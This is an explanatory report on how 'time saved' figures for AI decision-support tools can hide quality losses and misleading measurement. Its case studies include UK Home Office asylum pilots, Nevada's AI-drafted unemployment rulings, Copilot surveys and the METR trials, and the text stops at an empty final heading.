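# Why time-saved metrics mislead when evaluating AI support for judgment tasks

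## What does a "time saved" figure measure, and what is a judgment task?

In evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) at work, *time saved* is the difference between how long a task takes without an AI tool and how long it takes with one, in minutes or as a share of the unaided time. Governments and hospitals use such figures when deciding whether to roll out software that summarises case files, searches policy documents or drafts clinical notes. The measure works well for jobs with a fixed output, such as addressing a thousand envelopes, because finishing sooner frees time for other work. It works much less well for deciding whether an asylum seeker would be safe back in the country they fled, or which illness is causing a set of symptoms. People can finish that kind of work sooner by doing it worse, and the time saved doesn't show whether they have.

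### Judgment tasks and decision support

A *judgment task* is work in which a person weighs incomplete or conflicting evidence to reach a decision that no simple rule settles. Competent people disagree about such decisions, often by more than people expect. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a study of judges' sentencing in criminal cases. The average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average.

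Medicine, law and business analysis involve many judgment tasks. A doctor must decide which diagnosis to act on from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. A judge must establish what happened, find the relevant law and apply it to those facts. A sales analyst must forecast next year's revenue. Ten analysts may well give ten different forecasts, and nobody can check them until that year is over.

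*Decision support* is an AI tool that summarises, searches, recommends or drafts while a person remains responsible for the decision. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, gives the example of a program that proposes possible diagnoses for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. Under the statute that the guidance interprets, such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. That review takes time, so a clinician who skips it will look more productive than one who does it.

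The tool's task is usually narrower than the person's. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that even an incorrect AI diagnosis may prompt a clinician to run a test or schedule an early follow-up, which might help the patient. An evaluator who times or scores only the tool's part of the work can miss benefits and drawbacks in the rest.

Clerical work is different because someone can check the output at a glance. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, guidance on the EU's AI Act, separates the two kinds of work in courts. It classes software that analyses the facts of a case, identifies the applicable law and drafts the reasoning of a judgment as high-risk, but not software that verifies the payment of court fees, looks up delivery addresses or sends out documents. A clerk can see straight away whether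 a fee arrived, but checking whether a draft judgment has weighed two witnesses correctly means reading the testimony, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save.

A single product can have functions on both sides of the boundary. The Commission treats plain speech-to-text transcription of hearings as administrative, but adds that this could change if an AI system also selects the key arguments from the transcript. The Commission bases this distinction on legal function, not on how easy the output is to check. Even in a plain transcript of a long hearing, a wrong word may take hours of listening to find.

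### How evaluators build the figure

The time saving an evaluator reports can depend on where they decide the task starts and stops, how they count the minutes, whom they compare with, and how they average.

A "time saved" figure depends on which part of a task is timed. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reported that caseworkers with an AI summary tool were 23 minutes faster per case, a saving of 32%. That figure covers only one part of the decision, the review of interview transcripts. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a systematic review, includes studies that timed the writing of clinical notes, paperwork outside scheduled hours, or the consultation itself. All of these are called documentation time, but a tool could shorten one while lengthening another.

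The minutes come from a clock or from people's own accounts. Many hospitals can take them from the audit logs of their electronic record systems. Elsewhere, staff log their own times case by case, as the asylum caseworkers did, or estimate the saving afterwards in a survey. A survey cannot detect a slowdown if it asks people how much time AI has saved them but offers no answer for tasks that took longer. Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that some productivity research uses surveys like this.

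Measuring a time saving also requires a *comparison group* of people working, or cases handled, without the tool. One primary-care pilot of automatic note-writing, *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, lost the documentation times of its control group, so it could not directly measure the time saved. The most trustworthy comparison comes from a *randomised trial*, which assigns people or cases by chance to work with or without the tool, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. Many evaluators instead compare the same staff before and after the tool arrives, so the result also reflects anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a quieter season or an easier run of cases.

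Averaging looks harmless and is not. Imagine two cases. A short one goes from 10 minutes to 15 with the tool, which is 50% slower, and a long one goes from 100 minutes to 70, which is 30% faster. The average of the two percentages is a 10% slowdown. Yet the total fell from 110 minutes to 85, a saving of 23%. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, recommends the version based on totals, because it answers the question a manager is asking. In symbols,

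$$\tau = 1 - \frac{\text{mean assisted time}}{\text{mean unaided time}}$$

where τ is time saved as a share. Other researchers report medians. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which 21 clinicians took a median of 186 seconds to summarise a consultation with AI help and 202 without, a saving of 8%.

The study included only 21 clinicians, so repeating it might well give a different number. Researchers express this uncertainty with a *confidence interval*. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. A wide interval that includes zero means the tool may not have saved any time.

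If a saving is given both in minutes and as a percentage, readers can calculate how long the task took with and without the tool. For the asylum tool, the unaided time is 23 ÷ 0.32, or about 72 minutes, and the assisted time is 72 − 23, or about 49. (Because both published numbers are rounded, the unaided time could be anything from 69 to 75 minutes.) The calculation is useful because it shows what length of time the percentage is based on. If the whole decision, including the interview, research and writing, took six hours (an invented figure), the same 23 minutes would be a saving of about 6%.

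### Four sources of the same speedup

Suppose an office reports this change, from 72 minutes to 49. The 23-minute drop can have four causes, and in practice several of them combine.

The tool may have removed clerical steps. The European Commission's guidance mentions software that extracts the names and roles of parties, lawyers and witnesses from a claim so that court staff can prepare summonses. The judge still does the same reading and thinking. If the names are right, the time saved is real, as it was with the envelopes.

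A tool may save time by getting better evidence to the person sooner. The Home Office also tried a search assistant for its notes on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, and caseworkers who had it spent 37 minutes less per case on that research. Some said it helped them quickly find what was relevant to their case. A caseworker who finds the right passage in two minutes and then reads it with full attention can judge the case just as well. The decision may even improve, since people who search by hand under pressure sometimes stop before they find what they need.

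Or the person may have read, thought or checked less. Lijo illustrates this with two imaginary analysts preparing a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. Both get the same AI draft. One checks it against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 84 minutes to the first's 56, but leaves both wrong figures in the brief.

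Carelessness is one reason people check too little. Another is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it also affects experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The experimenters simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these percentages do not carry over to a working clinic,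 but they do show how much a plausible suggestion can sway even experienced radiologists.

A careful person should spend less time checking a tool's output if the tool almost never errs or its errors do little harm. But a short completion time doesn't show whether the person had good reason to check less. Parker reports that social workers who used AI transcription differed significantly in how long they spent checking the transcripts, so the same software could save much more time in one office than in another without working any better there.

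Finally, the work may have moved to other people or to later dates. In the asylum pilot, technical specialists reviewed every AI summary for accuracy before it was used and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute figure leaves out their time because it covers only caseworkers. Work is also postponed when nobody catches a mistake and a colleague, an appeal judge or the next doctor has to correct it later. Lijo describes such time as having gone "from me to whoever finds my mistake".

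The clock shows 49 minutes in all four cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check which documents the person opened, who else handled the file, and whether the finished decision holds up under independent review.

### Why organisations measure time more often than quality

Evaluators look at those other things much less often. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports that an Ada Lovelace Institute briefing on AI in the public sector found most studies focus narrowly on time savings or cost reductions. The pattern is similar in medicine. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. She counted five that systematically measured efficiency and clinician satisfaction, but none that made a structured comparison of AI-written and human notes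 or assessed automation bias. She chose the six as illustrations and had no access to whatever the hospitals measured privately, so the count is only suggestive.

Time is easier to measure than quality, partly because measuring it costs less. A record system that already logs when a clinician opens and closes a note supplies the times almost for free, and people agree on what a minute is. Assessing quality requires experts to review the evidence case by case, without an answer key to mark against. They can disagree about whether a decision was sound, just as two judges can differ by years when sentencing the same case.

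Time savings are also easy to convert into money. Saving 23 minutes on each of 10,000 cases adds up to about 3,800 hours, which can be multiplied by an hourly wage and entered in a budget. The totals sound impressive even when each person saves little. Ekstrom cites a report that AI scribes saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in ten weeks at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente. More than 7,000 physicians took part in the rollout, so each saved less than 14 minutes per week on average. Missed diagnoses and wrongly refused claims have no comparable conversion rate, or at least none that both a finance department and a patient would accept.

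Three of the six scribe evaluations followed clinicians for ten weeks or less, which is long enough to get a stable average time, but errors in judgment can take far longer to come to light. Asylum appeals in Britain took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN, an immigration-law information service, so an eight-week pilot would end long before a tribunal overturned a wrong refusal. A wrongly granted claim might never be discovered, since the person who received it has no reason to appeal. Errors may also be too rare for a small pilot to catch. By the standard formula that Lijo uses, an evaluator who audits 100 pieces of work and finds no error can say, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%. In an office that decides 10,000 cases a year, that could still mean almost 300 wrong decisions.

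Quality can still be measured within the timetable of a pilot. *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice* combined doctors' own reports of how long their notes took with blind ratings of documentation quality by outside assessors. Reported times fell without a matching fall in perceived quality, and the notes that took longer were not noticeably better.

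## How does a pilot's speedup become a case for deployment?

Between 2024 and 2026 the Home Office took two AI tools for asylum casework from small pilots to live use. One summarises interview transcripts and the other searches the government's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Ministers justified the tools mainly by the time they saved. The evaluation that measured those savings also contains findings about quality, which ministers mentioned far less often.

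### The two trials

The Home Office ran each trial in two decision-making units, the offices where caseworkers interview claimants and decide their claims. It used different units for each tool and chose them because they were available.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
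| Caseworkers in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Reported saving per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

About 12 of the 37 minutes came before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

The evidence for the summary tool is weaker than the evidence for the search tool. Its comparison group had only 15 people in each phase, so a few slow readers could account for much of the gap. Their 95 cases aren't 95 independent measurements, because a slow reader is slow on every case. For the search tool, the Home Office checked that both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and grounds for asylum. It reported no such check for the summaries, and it gave no confidence interval for either saving. It did acknowledge that it had not picked the units to represent the others and that staff had reported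 their own data.

### What the evaluation found about quality

The Home Office checked whether decisions got worse by assessing a "dip-sample" of finished decisions from each group and recording the assessments in Calibre, its quality assurance system. Similar proportions were "sustained", which presumably means the assessor found the decision sound. The department inferred that neither tool had affected quality. It published neither the proportions nor the sample size, so outsiders can't tell how large a fall in quality the check might have missed.

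The pilots were also compared against a low standard. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), John Tuckett, the independent inspector of Britain's borders and immigration system, published Calibre scores for April 2024 to March 2025, a period that covers both pilots. Assessors rated 51% of sampled decisions satisfactory, and 7% both unsatisfactory and wrong. Matching the comparison group therefore meant matching a process in which almost half the decisions were not rated satisfactory. Tuckett also had doubts about the scores. For the year to October 2025, his inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, the Home Office calculated 62%, and he could not reconcile the two figures.

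Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, raise a more basic objection in *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written for Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights campaign group. They argue that because a caseworker's job is to assess the facts that matter to a claim, a test of quality should measure how often the tools missed or misreported those facts. Comparing the overall results of two groups doesn't measure that. For the search tool, the Home Office published no error rate, only a survey in which 79% of respondents were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately and 5% were not.

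The survey on the summary tool had 26 respondents, fewer than half of those asked. The Home Office discarded a second round because only six people replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

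The department also interviewed 11 caseworkers about over-reliance, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak reassurance, since a caseworker who missed a fact because the summary left it out would have had no way of knowing.

### The specialists who checked every summary

In the pilot, specialists removed the 9% of summaries that were faulty before caseworkers saw any, and caseworkers handled those cases without a summary. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a human filter. An office that hands out summaries unchecked should expect about one in eleven to be faulty if the pilot's failure rate holds. Nobody measured how caseworkers decide claims when given a faulty summary.

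The filter may have affected the timings too. If the tool failed more often on long or confused interviews, the specialists were also removing slow cases from the assisted group. The Home Office does not say whether the 334 logged cases include the rejected ones.

It also does not report how long the specialists spent on their checks, and the 23 minutes exclude that time. Out of 100 summaries, caseworkers could use 91, saving roughly 91 × 23 = 2,093 minutes. If the 100 checks averaged more than about 21 minutes, the pilot saved no staff time. Looking for omissions means reading the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Caseworkers without the tool took about 72 minutes to review one, so the specialists' checks may well have used up the whole saving.

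That would have been a reasonable tradeoff for a safe trial if the trial had shown that the tool could later run without the filter. It could not show this, because no caseworker worked without the filter.

### The legal challenge and the government's reply

EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports the barristers' main conclusion that the department is probably acting unlawfully by not telling claimants that it uses AI on their cases. They also make an argument more relevant to the time savings, which is that it is hard to see where any saving would come from if a caseworker carefully reads the whole transcript to confirm the summary. Without that check, the decision rests partly on machine-written text and may overlook evidence that the law requires the caseworker to consider.

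The government replies that a person still makes the decision. The Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer of 28 April, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and cannot use the summary tool to decide one. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, object that caseworkers read text written by both tools before deciding, so the tools shape what they notice, whoever signs the decision. The briefing adds that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against its source. This is compatible with Norris's answer, since staff can read everything without comparing the output with the source.

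The barristers' dilemma isn't conclusive. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher on the basis of the claim, and someone who already knows what a claim is about can probably read the transcript faster without skipping any of it. The average time with the tool, 49 minutes, is about enough to read 50 pages at a page a minute. But skimming would have produced the same saving, and the Home Office published nothing on which parts of the transcripts caseworkers opened.

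Some caseworkers in the pilot said they saved little time because the summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. The barristers suggest a tool that would instead label the transcript and list, for example, the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. It would still cut search time, and the caseworker would read the claimant's own words.

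### What happened after the pilots

The search tool had reached every decision-making unit by July 2025. Tuckett found that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In his survey that summer, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used it. He also asked whether AI tools had made respondents more productive and efficient. Of the 137 who gave an opinion, 55 agreed, 38 disagreed and 44 were neutral. Some had other AI tools in mind, so their answers are only a rough guide to the search tool, but they are much less enthusiastic than an average saving of 37 minutes would suggest.

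The summary tool took longer. In November 2025 Norris told Parliament that the department planned a full rollout in the new year. On 24 March 2026 the tool was still awaiting "operationalisation". On 20 April Norris described both tools as in use, but wrote in the same answer that the summary tool had not yet been rolled out. It went live on 27 April.

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring them continuously from the start. The Home Office was still setting out how it would monitor the summary tool when it went live. When an MP asked how the department would stop inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris described routine quality checks on interviews and decisions, and a mailbox where staff could report errors in the search tool. He did not mention any check on summaries before caseworkers read them, although every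 summary in the pilot had been checked this way.

The first figures from live use are worse than the pilot's. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the department's experts sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and that 22% failed a first assessment. At a second stage, 30 of the 56 summaries they examined also failed. If the experts sampled at random, the 95% confidence interval around 22% runs from about 17% to 28%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from the pilot's 9%. A stricter marking standard could explain it, and Open Rights Group acknowledges that it doesn't know exactly what counted as a failure.

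The group estimates that the experts checked only 0.3% of about 70,000 cases. The 70,000 looks high, since the queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 the previous November. Even if the true number were a quarter of that, the experts would have checked only slightly more than 1%. Norris wrote in April 2026 that experts were still testing the search tool, but his colleague Anna Turley confirmed in August that this testing had ended.

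Open Rights Group also found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions per month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. A shorter queue and changes in staffing would also affect output, so these figures don't show that the tools slowed anyone down. But the minutes saved have not shown up as more decisions or shorter waits.

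According to the latest report on the tools' status, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (27 October 2026), the Home Office says it monitors both tools regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout. Tuckett's inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the next year, but would not confirm whether it would inspect the tools.

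### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment department gave its AI tool a larger share of the judgment. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The tool, which Google runs, reads the hearing transcript and drafts the ruling for the referee to approve. In 2024 Carl Stanfield, an IT administrator at the department, told The Nevada Independent that the process took three hours on average and that the AI could issue a ruling within five minutes. He called the saving "pretty phenomenal".

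The five minutes cover only the AI's part. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026) reports the department's estimate that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. A three-hour case would still finish more than two hours sooner. But the department said that some cases took only 10 minutes without AI, and those would take longer with it.

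In 2025 the department entered the project for an award from NASCIO, an association of American states' chief information officers. The results table in the entry, Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), lists decision turnaround time as "Reduced by up to 75%". It lists case consistency and equity as "Significantly Improved", without giving a number. The entry includes no error rate. It also credits the project with getting benefits to Nevadans sooner.

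Yet in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals. The tool had sometimes cited the wrong state law or failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected. The contract requires the tool's rulings to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. A tool that barely met this standard would get one draft in ten wrong, and the referee would have to notice the error during the review. The department has since put the tool into use, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent.

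### How the caveats dropped out

In the British case, the first caveats disappeared within the evaluation. The key findings at the front give both savings and describe the pilots as small, but leave out the 9% and the 23%. The wording on decision quality also becomes more certain, although the evidence is the same dip-sample. At the front, the tools "did not appear" to affect the quality of decisions, while in the conclusion, the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality".

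*Sex offenders to be stripped of refugee protections*, a Home Office press release of 28 April 2025, said in a few lines that AI would speed up asylum processing "without compromising on the quality of human decisions" and could save "up to an hour per case". It came out a day before the evaluation, so nobody outside the department could yet compare the two. The hour is the sum of the average savings from two tools, 23 and 37 minutes. Different caseworkers in different units had tested each tool, and the department had not tested them together. Adding the averages assumes that the savings don't overlap. The press release didn't mention the pilots, their size or the specialists who had checked the summaries.

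The minutes saved were then restated as percentages and years. In *AI deployed to reduce asylum backlog*, Angela Eagle, then the minister for asylum, told Chambers that the tools could cut the time spent searching policy notes by nearly half and the time spent summarising cases by nearly a third. The summarising figure matches the pilot's 32%, but the search figure can't be checked against the evaluation, which gives no percentage for that tool. Each figure is a share of the time spent on one activity, though a listener could easily take it for a share of the time spent on the whole decision.

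The same news report multiplied the hour by a backlog of more than 90,000 cases to get nearly 44 years of working time. The arithmetic is correct for a 40-hour week with no holidays. But the figure also assumes that every waiting case still needed all the work that the tools speed up, and that every summary would be usable.

Critics also leave out details. Campbell, in *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, rightly points out that the press briefing omitted the rejected summaries. He also repeats a news report that half the testers said the tool had given them wrong information, a figure that does not appear in the evaluation. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) quotes the 23- and 37-minute figures, then asserts that no research shows such tools improving productivity in this setting, although the pilot is weak evidence that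 they do.

Ministers gave Parliament different figures depending on what MPs asked. When an MP asked in March 2026 about the merits of using AI to process asylum claims, Norris repeated both savings, including the 32% and the split of the 37 minutes, and noted that the evaluation was public. He gave none of the findings on quality. When an MP asked about error rates in April, Norris supplied the 9%, the 23% and the number of logged cases, but still no error rate for the search tool.

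The last step is the business case, where someone multiplies the minutes saved per case by the number of cases and by a wage. The Home Office did not do this in its evaluation, writing that judging value for money would need a larger sample, the full costs of deployment and an understanding of what else in the asylum system would have to change. The press release had already linked the tools to the government's search for £45 billion of productivity savings. Saved minutes can go straight into a calculation of such savings, but the 9% of summaries that were faulty can be included only after someone works out what a faulty summary costs.

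## Is the reported time really saved?

A business case that multiplies minutes saved by cases and wages depends on those minutes really having been saved. Many published savings are based on what staff remember or guess, and even the asylum caseworkers reported their own times. When researchers compare such estimates with measured times, the two often differ.

### What two government surveys averaged

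Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 state employees in a year-long pilot that ended in March 2025, and reported that they saved 95 minutes per day. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), the figure averages participants' estimates from an exit survey. All the participants had volunteered, and only 136 gave any feedback during the pilot. The state warned that the participants did not represent its workforce, and that people who had stopped using ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys.

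Participants also estimated that they spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT. The state doesn't say whether the 95 minutes saved already account for this time. If they don't, the net saving is only 60 minutes.

These details were soon omitted. When the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania announced that it was expanding its use of AI, it attributed the 95 minutes to all 175 employees. By October 2026, the words "per day" were missing too. *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use* (McCue, 2026) said that staff saved an average of 95 minutes when they used ChatGPT to draft and summarise long documents, which a reader could take as the saving on each document.

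The British government's best-known figure for time saved with AI is 26 minutes a day, from a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), staff chose a band for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts used the midpoint of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes. That cap lowers the average if some people really saved two hours, but the survey also had no option for lost time, which raises it.

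The average covers the 7,115 people who answered, out of 20,000 with a licence. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas in a typical month about a fifth of licence holders didn't open it, so the survey over-represents keen users. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes per licence. The service advised readers to consider the self-reported savings alongside other research. *AI in Government* (2025), the ministerial statement that presented the trial to Parliament, said the trial had used "a robust methodology".

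### Diaries against a clock

The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in the trial, examined the time savings more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked its licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. To correct for false savings, the department counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person threw away Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot.

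The correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and changed image generation from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The rule undervalues extra work that was worth doing, but it prevents an office from counting time saved on images it didn't need.

The corrected savings, weighted by how often staff did each task, come to about two hours per respondent per week, or 24 minutes per working day. That is close to the 26 minutes from the national survey, so the answer bands probably didn't distort the survey figure much. But both numbers depend on people guessing how long the work would have taken without Copilot.

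To test the guesses, the department watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without it do the same short tasks.

| Task | Average saving in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot (min:sec) | Observed time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 0.6 hours | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Making slides | none | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summarising reports | 0.8 hours | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing emails | 0.2 hours | 7:30 | 7:43 |

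The diaries were wrong about data analysis and slides, in opposite directions. Copilot users also did both tasks less accurately, according to an assessor who didn't know who had used it. With eleven people, one fast or slow worker can shift any of these averages a lot, so the table is better evidence that diary times can differ from clocked times than of how long tasks take with Copilot.

### Why work with AI can feel faster than it is

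Larger experiments have since measured the same mismatch. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers, naming an Olympic medallist or summarising a 200-word passage. They asked 600 people to predict how long such tasks would take with and without a chatbot. They also randomly assigned 1,001 people to do the tasks either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and measured their times with a hidden timer.

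People expected to need 99 seconds without AI and 43.3 with it, a saving of 55.7 seconds. They actually took 93.7 and 86.2 seconds, a saving of 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the error was in their prediction for working with AI. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had predicted for the whole task with AI. On the easier version of each task, people were 10 seconds slower with AI.

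Experience with the tool made the error worse. In another experiment with 592 people, those who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The group that had used AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a companion experiment with 1,237 people by the same researchers, proposes as an explanation that people may mistake lower effort for shorter time. Participants rated the effort of each task on a standard questionnaire, the NASA-TLX. People with AI took about as long overall as people without it, but rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Time and effort were only weakly correlated (0.26), so a tool can make a task feel easier without reducing the time it takes.

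That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test it directly. A direct test would change how much effort a task takes while keeping its length the same, then ask people how long it took. Some results from the larger study also fit the explanation poorly. If people judged time by effort, their mistakes about the two should match. Instead, they underestimated how long tasks take with AI but were right about the effort, and they overestimated the effort of working alone but were right about the time. Using AI also made their beliefs about time less accurate without significantly changing their beliefs about effort. Another possible cause, which Yu and colleagues suggest, is that people have too little experience of working with AI to picture it in detail, and so predict that it will be quick.

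All the tasks took less than five minutes, and no asylum claims depended on the answers. AI may well save time on longer work. Even in the companion experiment, it saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

### The METR trials

The best-known evidence on longer work comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source software, and randomly assigned 246 of their real tasks to be done with or without AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) recounts that the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

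That result is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents that write and test code on their own, and the results pointed towards a speedup. METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

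METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the most enthusiastic AI users were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Tasks had also become harder to time, since people worked on something else while an agent ran. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, and the tools have changed again since.

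So the original trial no longer supports the claim that AI slows programmers down. It still shows that skilled people can misjudge a tool's effect by about 40 percentage points, even after finishing the task. They can also underestimate the benefit. Lobentanzer describes an earlier trial in which programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but guessed that it had made them about 35% more productive. An evaluator therefore can't correct a self-reported saving by subtracting a fixed percentage.

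### One data set, two headlines

Even when tasks are timed with a clock, the size of the effect depends on the choice of average. Suppose two tasks each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, one takes 90 minutes and the other 160, so the time ratios are 0.9 and 1.6. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, a 25% increase in time, while their geometric mean is 1.2, a 20% increase.

A *geometric mean ratio* multiplies the ratios and takes the root, here the square root because there are two of them:

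$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 1.6} = 1.20$$

By this measure, AI made the work 20% slower. A *ratio of means* divides the average time with AI by the average time without:

$$\frac{(90 + 160)/2}{(100 + 100)/2} = \frac{125}{100} = 1.25$$

Now the slowdown is 25%. The geometric mean ratio describes a typical task and gives less weight to the one that went badly, while the ratio of means describes total hours and equals 1 − τ. In a real trial, each task is usually done only once, so researchers can't calculate a ratio for each task. Instead, they get the geometric mean ratio by comparing the average logarithm of the times in the two groups.

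Lijo applied both measures to METR's original 246 tasks. The geometric mean ratio gave a slowdown of 18.8%, which rounds to METR's published 19%, and the ratio of means gave 24.0%. As in the example, the results differ mainly because times varied more with AI than without. For the returning programmers in the second trial, the same choice of measure changes the saving from 18% to 25%.

Both slowdown figures correct for a chance difference in task length. The programmers forecast an average of 116 minutes for the tasks assigned to AI and 106 for the others. Without that correction, the slowdowns would be 23% and 34%. Lijo also recalculated the confidence interval for the 18.8% figure with a method suited to small samples, and the new interval just included zero.

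An average can't show how often AI helped. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### Clinical notes and police reports

Doctors' notes are a good test of whether perceived time savings are real, because record systems log how long the notes take. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians who used AI scribes. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely than the others to show a saving in the logs. The scribes did have a modest effect. Documentation took about 30 seconds less per scheduled hour for every ten-percentage-point increase in a physician's use of the scribe. The physicians who had been slowest at their notes benefited most.

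Microsoft advertised an average saving of five minutes per consultation for its scribe, DAX Copilot. Independent studies have found much less. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 physicians used DAX, the rival scribe Nabla, or neither. Nabla cut the time spent in notes by 9.5% (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while DAX cut it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. In another study, DAX users saved about 46 seconds per patient compared with similar colleagues, but their after-hours time in the record system went up.

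The trial's percentages cover all consultations, including those where the physician left the scribe off. Physicians used the scribes in about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those assigned one never used it. If Nabla affected only the notes it helped write, its 9.5% saving across all consultations would be nearer 30% on those notes. A hospital deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the 9.5%, while a doctor deciding whether to switch the scribe on needs the 30%. Microsoft's figure of five minutes per consultation is a poor guide to either decision, because it covers more of the consultation than the note.

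Police reports, like clinical notes, turn a recorded encounter into an official account. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of software that drafts these reports from body-camera audio, covering 85 officers and 755 reports in one American police department. The software did not significantly change how long officers took to write a report. Editing a draft can evidently take as long as writing one, at least for officers who are already quick at routine reports.

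### What people do with the time they save

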